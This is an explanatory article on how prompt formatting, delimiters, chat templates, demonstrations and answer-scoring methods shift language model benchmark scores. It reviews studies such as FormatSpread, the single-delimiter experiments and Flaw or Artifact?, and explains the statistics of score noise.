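# How prompt format, system prompts, special tokens and demonstrations change language model evaluation scores

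## The parts of an evaluation prompt and how answers are scored

Researchers and companies compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for instance, tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and ARC consists of school science questions. A model seldom receives a benchmark question alone. Whoever runs the evaluation adds instructions, perhaps some solved examples, labels and line breaks, and for most current models, markers that divide the text into conversation turns. The model's output depends on all of this text, so changing the text around a question can change the model's answer and its benchmark score.

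### Tokens, models and learning from the prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark, and a word's token often includes the space before it. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding) gives one fixed output, while drawing at random according to the probabilities can give a different output each time.

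Differences that a person would hardly notice can change the tokens. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running evaluations. The standard therefore puts a space before each option label, so that the "B" in the list of options and the "B" that answers the question are the same token. Measurement thus depends on the rendered prompt, the exact sequence of tokens the model receives after all templates are applied.

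Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues the prompt it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Tülu 3 is an instruction-tuned model, which means its developers trained it further to answer requests. This training usually uses a fixed conversation layout, as it did for Tülu 3.

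Both kinds of model can pick up a task from the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, called this in-context learning. The prompt contains an instruction, some solved examples or both, and the model does the task with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each solved example is a demonstration, and a prompt with k of them is a k-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only the instruction. Despite the name, the paper left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training.

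GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. Later evaluations generally use fewer. Gu and colleagues fix the number at five, and Lambert gives a usual range of three to eight or more. Demonstrations matter most for base models, because a short prompt can leave it unclear what sort of continuation the evaluator wants. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for including solved examples. Instruction-tuned models can usually work from the request alone, and it has become common to test them zero-shot, without demonstrations.

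### One question, two rendered prompts

Take a question about the Earth's core, adapted from one that Gu and colleagues use. For a base model, a two-shot prompt can be plain text:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. helium
 C. carbon dioxide
 D. nitrogen
Answer: C

Question: Which of these animals is a mammal?
 A. whale
 B. trout
 C. frog
 D. eagle
Answer: A

Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
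 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

A start-of-text token, not shown here, usually precedes the first word. It is a special token, a reserved vocabulary entry that marks structure and does not represent ordinary text. The first two questions, with their answers, are the demonstrations, and the blank line between them is a delimiter. The word "Question:", the letter labels, the full stops and the indentation are part of the prompt format, the layout that presents the task without changing what it asks. Other formats would work as well. Gu and colleagues found published evaluations that used "Q:" instead of "Question:" and labels written as "A.", "(A)" or between tags. The prompt ends at "Answer:" because a base model can only continue text, and after two demonstrations the natural continuation is a letter.

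An instruction-tuned model usually receives the same material as a conversation. The evaluation software holds a list of messages, each with a role, and a chat template turns the list into a single string, a step that can itself go wrong. For the question about the Earth's core the string contains, in this order:

| Part | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Start-of-text token | One special token |
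| System prompt | A marker that opens the system turn, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and a marker that closes the turn |
| User role marker | A marker that opens the user's turn |
| Instruction cue | "Answer the last question. End your reply with 'Answer:' and the letter of the correct option." |
| First demonstration | The question about plants, its four options and "Answer: C" |
| Delimiter | A blank line |
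| Second demonstration | The question about mammals, its four options and "Answer: A" |
| Delimiter | A blank line |
| Test question | The question about Earth's core and its four options, then a marker that closes the user's turn |
| Assistant role marker | A marker that opens the assistant's turn, with nothing after it |

The system prompt holds standing instructions. Lambert mentions the date and time as typical contents, along with corrections to a model's behaviour. Role markers indicate whose turn follows. The last marker prompts the model to reply, as the final "Answer:" did in the plain version. Without it, the model might continue the user's text. Markers differ between model families, so the same messages become different token sequences for different models. The evaluator could also have put each demonstration's question in a user turn and its answer in a separate assistant turn.

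An instruction cue is wording that tells the model how to do the task or how to give its answer. It can be much longer than the one above. For example, Lambert reproduces an MMLU cue from the Tülu 3 project that asks for concise reasoning and gives the required closing sentence twice. In tests of agents, where a model uses tools over many steps, a program called a harness adds tool definitions and more instructions, which makes the rendered prompt even longer.

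The benchmark's test set supplies one of the ten rows in the table. The demonstrations usually come from the same benchmark's training questions, but someone has to choose them. The rest comes from the evaluator, the model's developer or software defaults.

### Three ways of marking an answer

A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for checking whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the "Key Problem" of the field in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Evaluators commonly deal with it in three ways.

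**Comparing the probabilities of the options.** Here the model writes nothing. The evaluator appends each option in turn to the prompt x, runs the model, and reads off the probability of each of the option's tokens t₁ to tₘ. The option's score is the sum of their logarithms:

score = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Suppose the options are the letters A to D, and the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to B, 0.20 to C, 0.10 to A and 0.05 to D. The model's answer is B, which is correct. The remaining 0.15 is spread over tokens that are not options and doesn't affect the result. If all four probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the answer would still be B, even though the model would almost never write one of these letters when generating freely. The method only compares the options with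 each other, so its result may differ from what the model would write.

Qian and colleagues distinguish three forms of the question for this kind of scoring. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator compares the letters. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the full answer texts ("iron", "basalt" and so on) as continuations. In the hybrid form, the prompt lists the options without labels and the evaluator compares the full texts. Gu and colleagues note that the cloze form cannot handle an option such as "none of the above".

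Full answer texts also differ in length, and every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. Suppose "iron" is one token with a log-probability of −3.0, and another option has three tokens at −1.2 each. "Iron" has the higher sum, −3.0 against −3.6, but the other option has the higher average per token, −1.2 against −3.0, so the scoring method alone changes which answer is selected. Evaluators may divide the sum by the number of tokens or characters. They may also subtract the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely regardless of the question.

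Scoring by probabilities involves no random draw, so it gives the same result every time apart from small numerical differences. It requires access to the probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues observed in 2024 that many commercial interfaces did not provide them. Lambert writes that scoring by option probabilities is now more common for models still in pretraining, while scoring generated answers is more common after instruction tuning.

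**Some evaluations match the generated text against a rule.** The model writes a reply, and a program applies an answer extraction rule to find the final answer in it. For example, a rule in the documentation of NVIDIA's evaluation library takes the letter that follows "Answer:". *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, lists looser and stricter rules, from finding the target anywhere in the output to requiring that the whole output equal it.

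Parseability is the share of replies from which the extraction rule recovers a valid answer. Evaluators choose how to score the remaining replies. Inspect counts a reply without the required pattern as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. The reported accuracy is then parseability multiplied by accuracy on the parseable replies. For example, a model with 90% parseability that is right in 90% of its parseable replies scores 81%. A new prompt can change either factor, and the score alone does not show which one changed.

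**Asking another model to judge.** The judge receives the question, the reply and a criterion, and returns a grade. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes Inspect's default version, in which the judge reasons first and ends with a C for correct or an I for incorrect. A program then extracts that letter, so scoring still depends on a rule for reading text. If the program can't read the judge's grade, Inspect leaves that item out of the denominator, whereas it would count an unreadable answer from the tested model as wrong. Judges often run with random sampling switched on, and their grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next.

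The second and third methods can score the same correct answer differently. Suppose the model replies to the conversation above with "Earth's core is mostly iron, so the answer is B." A rule that looks for "Answer:" and a letter marks the reply wrong because it has no colon. A judge with the criterion "B, iron" should mark it right. The prompt did ask for the colon, and leaving it out is a real failure if other software has to read the reply, but the rule has rejected a correct answer if the score is supposed to measure knowledge of the Earth. Biderman and colleagues warn that it is difficult to separate format compliance from correctness without the outputs and the extraction code. How much of the measured effect of prompts arises this way is an empirical question.

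### How large a difference is noise

An accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible ones. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and an approximate 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. Gu and colleagues reported 77.2% for Llama 3 8B, a base model of 2024, on the 500 questions of the OpenBookQA benchmark. The standard error is √(0.772 × 0.228/500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 73.5% to 80.9%. With 5,000 questions the standard error would fall to 0.6 points. Even on a few thousand questions, a gap of two points between two models is frequently within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents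 a software library for such comparisons.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. For the reading benchmark DROP, Miller calculated a standard error about three times as large after accounting for the grouping.

Comparing two prompts calls for a different standard error, because the same model answers the same questions under both. This standard error depends on the number of item flips, which are questions whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose a new prompt raises the score on 500 questions from 77.2% to 79.2%, a net gain of ten questions. If 30 answers became right and 20 became wrong, Miller's formula for paired differences gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and the two-point gain could easily be chance. If ten became right and none became wrong, the standard error is 0.6 points,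 and chance is an unlikely explanation. With greedy decoding or option probabilities, answers are not sampled at random, so the change on those 500 questions is real in both cases. The standard error helps to judge whether the change would carry over to other questions of the same kind.

These formulas don't account for the choice of prompt. A standard error of 1.9 points describes the uncertainty from the draw of questions when every other row of the table stays fixed, but someone with equally good reasons could have filled in those rows differently. The spread, which is the best score minus the worst across a set of prompts for the same task, measures how much the score varies with those choices. This leaves open which parts of the rendered prompt change the score, how large those changes are compared with the standard error, and what a single benchmark score can mean if another reasonable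 prompt would have produced a different one.

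## Formatting changes that leave the task the same

Changing the separators, casing, labels or line breaks in a prompt leaves the test question as hard as it was. Yet several experiments since 2023 have found that such changes can shift a model's score, sometimes by tens of points. How much such a result matters depends first on whether the change left the task the same.

### Which changes count

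A format change preserves meaning if it alters only the prompt format, not the words of the instruction, demonstrations or question, and if anyone who could answer the question before the change can still answer it, with the same answer. The second condition is close to the test that *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies to its edits, which requires that the correct answer stay the same and that the prompt keep all the information needed to reach it.

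Writing a label as "comment:" instead of "COMMENT:" clearly meets both conditions.

A question mark used as the delimiter between demonstrations is harder to classify. It meets the first condition because it sits outside the questions. But when it replaces the line break after "Answer: C", the prompt reads "Answer: C?", which looks like a doubtful answer. Most readers would realise after a few demonstrations that the question mark is only a delimiter, and the correct answer to the test question has not changed. Still, because a question mark has a meaning of its own, a low score with this delimiter is weaker evidence of arbitrary behaviour than a low score with, say, a vertical bar.

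A typo fails the first condition, because it changes the words of the question. Whether it meets the second depends on where it falls. A reader can easily understand "meltde" as "melted", but a wrong digit in an arithmetic problem makes it a different problem. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions containing typos, deleted function words, or merged or split words, and it found crucial information missing in only five. Tran (2026) reports in *perturber*, a software library of text edits, that a judge model found the same meaning in every text whose layout or padding had changed, but in only 74% of those with word-level edits. The two studies used different edits and put different questions to the judge, and a garbled sentence can change slightly in meaning but still have the same correct answer.

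A paraphrase changes the wording of a question, so each one needs checking against the original. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models decide between protecting a living being and an object, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts and had two other models independently compare each rewrite with its original. The analysis covered 262 matched prompts, and according to the paper, the result does not extend to arbitrary rewording. Typos and paraphrases keep the correct answer but change the text of the question, so results for them are not evidence about format alone.

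### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made the narrower class precise by writing a grammar for it. Their basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor d, a separator s and a slot for text. A function f sets the casing of the descriptor, and a string c joins the fields:

field = f(d) s {text}

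format = field₁ c field₂ c … c fieldₙ

In the format "Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}", the descriptors are "Passage" and "Answer", the separator is a colon and a space, and the joining string is a pair of vertical bars with a space on each side. A longer rule covers lists of options, whose labels can use letters, digits or Roman numerals and can look like "(A)", "A." or "[A]".

Two formats are equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors. All three of these are therefore equivalent:

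```
Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}

PASSAGE:: {text} || ANSWER:: {text}

passage {text}
answer {text}
```

Replacing "Passage" with "Text" would break the equivalence, because the grammar does not allow synonyms. Other rules keep a prompt coherent. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must also use I and II, and two separators that match in the original format must change together.

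A person would understand every format the grammar produces, but might not write some of them. For example, some formats use double colons, and the joining string can put a semicolon after a passage that already ends in a full stop. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this and report large differences in accuracy with and without such oddities.

### Searching for the best and worst format

For a set of formats p₁ to pₙ and a dataset D,

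spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ, D)

The spread between the highest and lowest scores depends on the set of formats tested as much as on the model. Adding a format can raise the spread but never lower it. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) notes that its own spreads, which cover five wordings, grow when the set has ten. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Noise also inflates the spread, because the calculation uses only the highest and lowest scores. If ten formats were equally good and each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the expected spread would still be about three points.

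With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, evaluating every format on every question takes 320,000 runs of the model. Sclar and colleagues' algorithm, FormatSpread, treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins. Each format is a machine, or arm, and its unknown payout is its accuracy on the full dataset. FormatSpread uses half its budget of model runs to find the best format and half to find the worst.

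Within each half the algorithm uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy, which starts out centred on the accuracy x of the task's original format. The starting distribution is normally Beta(5x/(1 − x), 5). In every round the algorithm

1. draws one random value from each format's distribution,
2. selects the format with the highest draw,
3. runs the model on a small batch of questions not yet tried with that format, and
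4. adds the number of right answers to the first parameter of that format's distribution and the number of wrong answers to the second.

Suppose the original format scores 60%. Every format then starts at Beta(7.5, 5), with a mean of 0.60. If one format gets 15 of 20 questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69. Its draw will be the highest more often, so it will be tested on more questions. A format that has done badly on many questions will rarely be chosen again, while one with few results still has a wide distribution and will occasionally be chosen. The second half of the search keeps all these counts but selects the format with the lowest draw.

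With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling found a pair of formats whose spread was within one point of the true spread. Dividing the budget equally among the formats came within four points. A simpler search that improves a format one small change at a time would probably fail. When Sclar and colleagues made two such changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

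### What the search found in the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested models that are now old: LLaMA-2 in three sizes, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. The 53 tasks, all classification or multiple choice, came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The demonstrations and their order stayed fixed, so only the format varied.

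Across ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2 13B. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, with instruction tuning, and with five demonstrations instead of one. In the wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2 70B, with weights compressed to four bits, had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88.

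Some of the changes behind these numbers were tiny. In one task, changing "COMMENT:" and "ANSWER:" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. In another, where the model had to say what type of stereotype a passage contained, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when answers were scored by the probabilities of the options. But the better format for a task can depend on the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the generated text began with the right answer, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

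Single changes did not typically have such extreme effects. Accuracy moved by five points or more for 11% of single changes when answers were scored by option probabilities, and for 24% when they were scored by matching the generated text.

Changing the format can also reverse which model scores higher, which is a more serious problem for benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 13B and 70B and found that when one model won by at least two points in one format, the other won by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so an evaluator who saw only one of the two formats would have reported a clear winner.

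Using the same format for every model makes a comparison consistent but does not solve this, because the format can still favour one of the models. When one of two formats was worse for LLaMA-2 7B, it was also worse for LLaMA-2 13B in 57% of cases, while chance would give 50%. The figure for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version was 61%.

### One character between demonstrations

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the delimiter between demonstrations. They tried 30 delimiters (the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols). The four open models were instruction-tuned releases from 2024. Each received the demonstrations and the test question together in one user turn. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge).

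| Model | Best MMLU score (%) | Worst MMLU score (%) | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 (@) | 32.97 (?) | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

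(Su and colleagues' summary gives Qwen a spread of 23.5 points, but it overlooks the dollar sign, which has the lowest score in their full results.)

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of each score is around 0.4 points and sampling noise cannot explain these spreads. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to format. On CommonsenseQA, the 70B Llama had a larger spread than the 8B one. Adding demonstrations did not remove the effect either. On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' questions into categories, the 8B model's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations.

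The question mark accounts for some of the most extreme figures. It was the worst delimiter in six of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark, including GPT-4o on MMLU. Without it, GPT-4o's spread falls from 45.6 points to 29.7, and without the colon as well, to 17.6. That is still large, and none of the remaining delimiters suggests doubt as a question mark might. GPT-4o's figures also come from a different method, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities that Su and colleagues needed. They instead extracted answers from generated text, using a rule they had written after the standard one failed. Some of the 45.6 points may reflect that rule.

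In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, changing the delimiter can change which model leads, even when all models share it. Among the three smaller models, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama 3.1 8B never leads. Su and colleagues' claim that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead therefore holds only if different models may use different delimiters.

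The scores are also low. Llama 3.1 8B never got above 52% on MMLU, whereas *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports 65% to 67% for the base version of the same model with lettered options. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 57% to 58% with every delimiter, more than the 8B model scored with its best one. These gaps suggest that the protocol itself lowers accuracy. It compares the probabilities of option letters in a chat layout, where an instruction-tuned model may be more likely to begin its answer with a sentence. The published settings also remove the space that normally separates "Answer:" from the letter in each demonstration. Su and colleagues say they wanted a simple, consistent procedure rather than the highest scores.

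A single character probably changes a model's score more when the model could plausibly produce several kinds of output. If so, spreads of 16 to 29 points overstate the effect of the delimiter in a well-designed evaluation. The fine-tuned 3B model's spread of only 1.2 points on MMLU is consistent with this, but there is no score from before fine-tuning to compare it with. The ARC-Challenge results are also consistent with it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42% to 48% there, about what *Models Know Models Best* reports for comparing full answer texts, and far below the 80% for lettered options. The ARC runs therefore probably did not depend on the model choosing a letter, and their spreads were much smaller.

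Su and colleagues studied what the delimiter does inside a model with a lookup task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model has to return the value for one key. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then compared line breaks with spaces by removing parts of the input and measuring how much the output changed. The score for the correct key relative to the other keys was 25% higher with line breaks, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues conclude that a good delimiter steers the model's attention to the right part of the prompt. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because a model that answers correctly has to depend on the correct key, whatever the reason for its success.

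As a remedy, they also tested adding a line to the prompt that named the delimiter. Averaged over all 30 delimiters, MMLU accuracy rose from 73.7% to 76.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 39.8% to 42.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. (The paper's summary table swaps the "yes" and "no" labels for MMLU, so it shows the largest gain for the wrong model.) On CommonsenseQA, the two Llama models gained 26 and 28 points, but the added line also stated that multiple-choice questions with answers would follow, which the earlier prompts for that benchmark apparently had not. Naming the delimiter may therefore explain only part of these gains.

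Higher averages did not always come with more stable scores. The spread narrowed in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark and widened in four. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 points to 46 because some delimiters benefited far more than others. Training on randomly varied delimiters did not help either. After that training, the 3B model's spread on MMLU was 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

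### Broader edits and newer models

Romanou and colleagues cover more recent models and a wider range of edits. Their study, in its version of October 2026, takes existing benchmarks and applies four types of edit:

- Word-level edits include typos, deleted function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
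- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question in one of three ways.

Only padding and some of the extra spaces are pure format changes. The table shows the drop in average accuracy, in points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most damaging edit of each type. The prompts had no demonstrations.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
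| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

In the study by Romanou and colleagues, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (both from 2025), handled padding fairly well. Padding, which adds extra spaces or line breaks around the question, is the purest format change in the study. Claude did slightly better with it and GPT-5 lost less than two points, while the open models lost between 5 and 22. The intervals are wide because they reflect only six benchmarks, and GPT-5's runs from 0 to 11 points. Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones, which is right for word-level edits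 but not for padding.

The word-level figures come from harsh default settings, which give each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos and each character in a selected word a 50% chance of being changed. Real users seldom write like that. Claude lost 4.3 points under these settings and GPT-5 lost 9.3. In programming tests, word-level edits reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to under 1%, mostly because the model copied the broken words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run. A person could easily read those prompts, but a stray space can break a program, so the edits in effect changed the task.

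A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between near-equal neighbours. The rank correlations are more informative because they reflect how much the order changed. With six models, one swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without demonstrations, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, 0.67 after padding with quotation marks, and 0.63 after padding with line breaks. Padding therefore reordered the models considerably, and the other edits reordered them less. Romanou and colleagues also separate the variation in correct answers due to question difficulty from the variation due to the edits.

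Reasoning before answering might be expected to help, since it gives a model the chance to work out what a garbled question meant. With Claude Opus 4.5 it helped a little. Under three word-level edits, accuracy fell by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. (Both numbers are smaller than Claude's in the table, partly because this comparison leaves out questions from which the software could not extract an answer.)

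A newer model showed the opposite result. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one character with a neighbouring key in 10% of words. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points across four benchmarks with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on. The difference between the two settings is uncertain because they used only 100 questions per benchmark for this model, but there is no sign that reasoning solved the problem. On the open models, tested on 1,000 questions per benchmark, inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" barely lowered accuracy. Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 84.0% with fillers, but 70.6% with mistyped keys. Damaged numbers account for most of the failures on GSM8K, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from questions that a careful reader could not have answered either.

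Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. When Tran replaced words with others that people easily confuse, accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed for any model tested, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

Researchers have studied pure format changes less in models from 2026. *dQwen3.5* (2026) presents small models that generate text by filling in many positions at once, and tests them on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Replacing the benchmark's usual begin and end markers with an ordinary code block raised one 0.8B model's score from 23.2% to 29.4%. An earlier checkpoint of the same model gained only 1.2 points, and the largest models scored slightly lower with the change. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of system prompts written in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best throughout,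 and more capable models were less sensitive to the format but still affected by it.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise reports that four instruction-tuned models differed sharply in their sensitivity to format, based on 140,000 outputs on seven tasks. Much of the difference in accuracy correlated with parseability, so some formats may mainly affect whether the scoring software can read the answer.

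## Whether the sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

When a new prompt lowers a score, the model may have given more wrong answers, or the scoring method may have marked more correct answers wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies, and that the models themselves are fairly robust.

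### The argument and the experiment behind it

The argument has four steps:

1. An instruction-tuned model usually gives the same answer to a question under different templates, but phrases it differently.
2. Option probabilities and rigid matching rules miss some right answers.
3. The template affects how the model phrases its answer, so the number of misses varies from template to template.
4. The score therefore changes even when the answers do not.

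Even if all four steps are true, the effect could still be small. Hua and colleagues therefore measured how much variation remains when a judge model marks the replies by their meaning.

They tested seven instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks are multiple choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions). The other three require free-form answers to mathematics problems (MATH), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about stories (NarrativeQA).

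GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into 12 templates, which change more than the prompt format. In the multiple-choice set, the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the reply all vary. One template asks for the words "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, while another ends with "Response:". Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the replies against the correct answer.

For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points when scoring by option probabilities and 0.5 points when scoring with the judge. With option probabilities, accuracy ranged from 25%, chance level for four options, to 90%.

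Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. Both correlations in each row of the table cover the same models. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, original scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
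|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The multiple-choice rows cover the four open models. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.92 means the ranking on ARC-Challenge hardly depended on the template. On GPQA, the ranking still varied with the template even when the judge was used. The paper's main figure for the judge on GPQA is higher (0.90), but it includes the three commercial models, which probably rank above the open ones under almost any template.

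On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changed both how answers were scored and what was scored, since the judge needs a written reply and option probabilities do not. The large improvement therefore shows that option probabilities are a poor guide to what the model would write, more so with some templates than others. For example, if a template asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen", the most likely first token is "I", and the probabilities of the option letters at that position may mean little. The improvement does not show that a rule misread the model's replies, because the model writes none when it is scored by option probabilities.

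Two papers from 2024 had already found this mismatch. In *Look at the Text*, Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by first-token probabilities and 50.8% when graded by its written answers, though for one Mistral model the two methods agreed to within half a point. *My Answer is C* reported that first-token scoring was also more sensitive to the prompt format. Most of the spreads in Su and colleagues' study of delimiters were also calculated from option probabilities.

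NarrativeQA and MATH give a cleaner test because the model writes an answer under both scoring methods. The original NarrativeQA rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". Replacing that rule with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, where the original rule simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, the judge brought almost no improvement. A carefully written rule can apparently do as well as a judge, which fits the argument that poor scoring causes the sensitivity.

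### Replies that the software cannot read

*Format Sensitivity Index* tests more directly whether the number of missed answers depends on the prompt. Deep Mehta put the same questions into five wrappers, which asked for a plain answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between begin and end markers, or reasoning followed by a final answer line. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times per wrapper. The index is the spread in accuracy across the wrappers. Mehta computed the same spread for parseability, and the table shows both in points, averaged over the benchmarks.

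| Model | Accuracy spread | Parseability spread |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Across the 140 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, parseability and accuracy correlated at 0.825. Some of that correlation is built in, because accuracy can never exceed parseability. Still, after allowing for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers, a ten-point rise in parseability went with a rise of about eight points in accuracy. For Qwen2.5 72B, whose replies were almost always parseable, a spread of 2.4 points on 200 questions could easily be noise.

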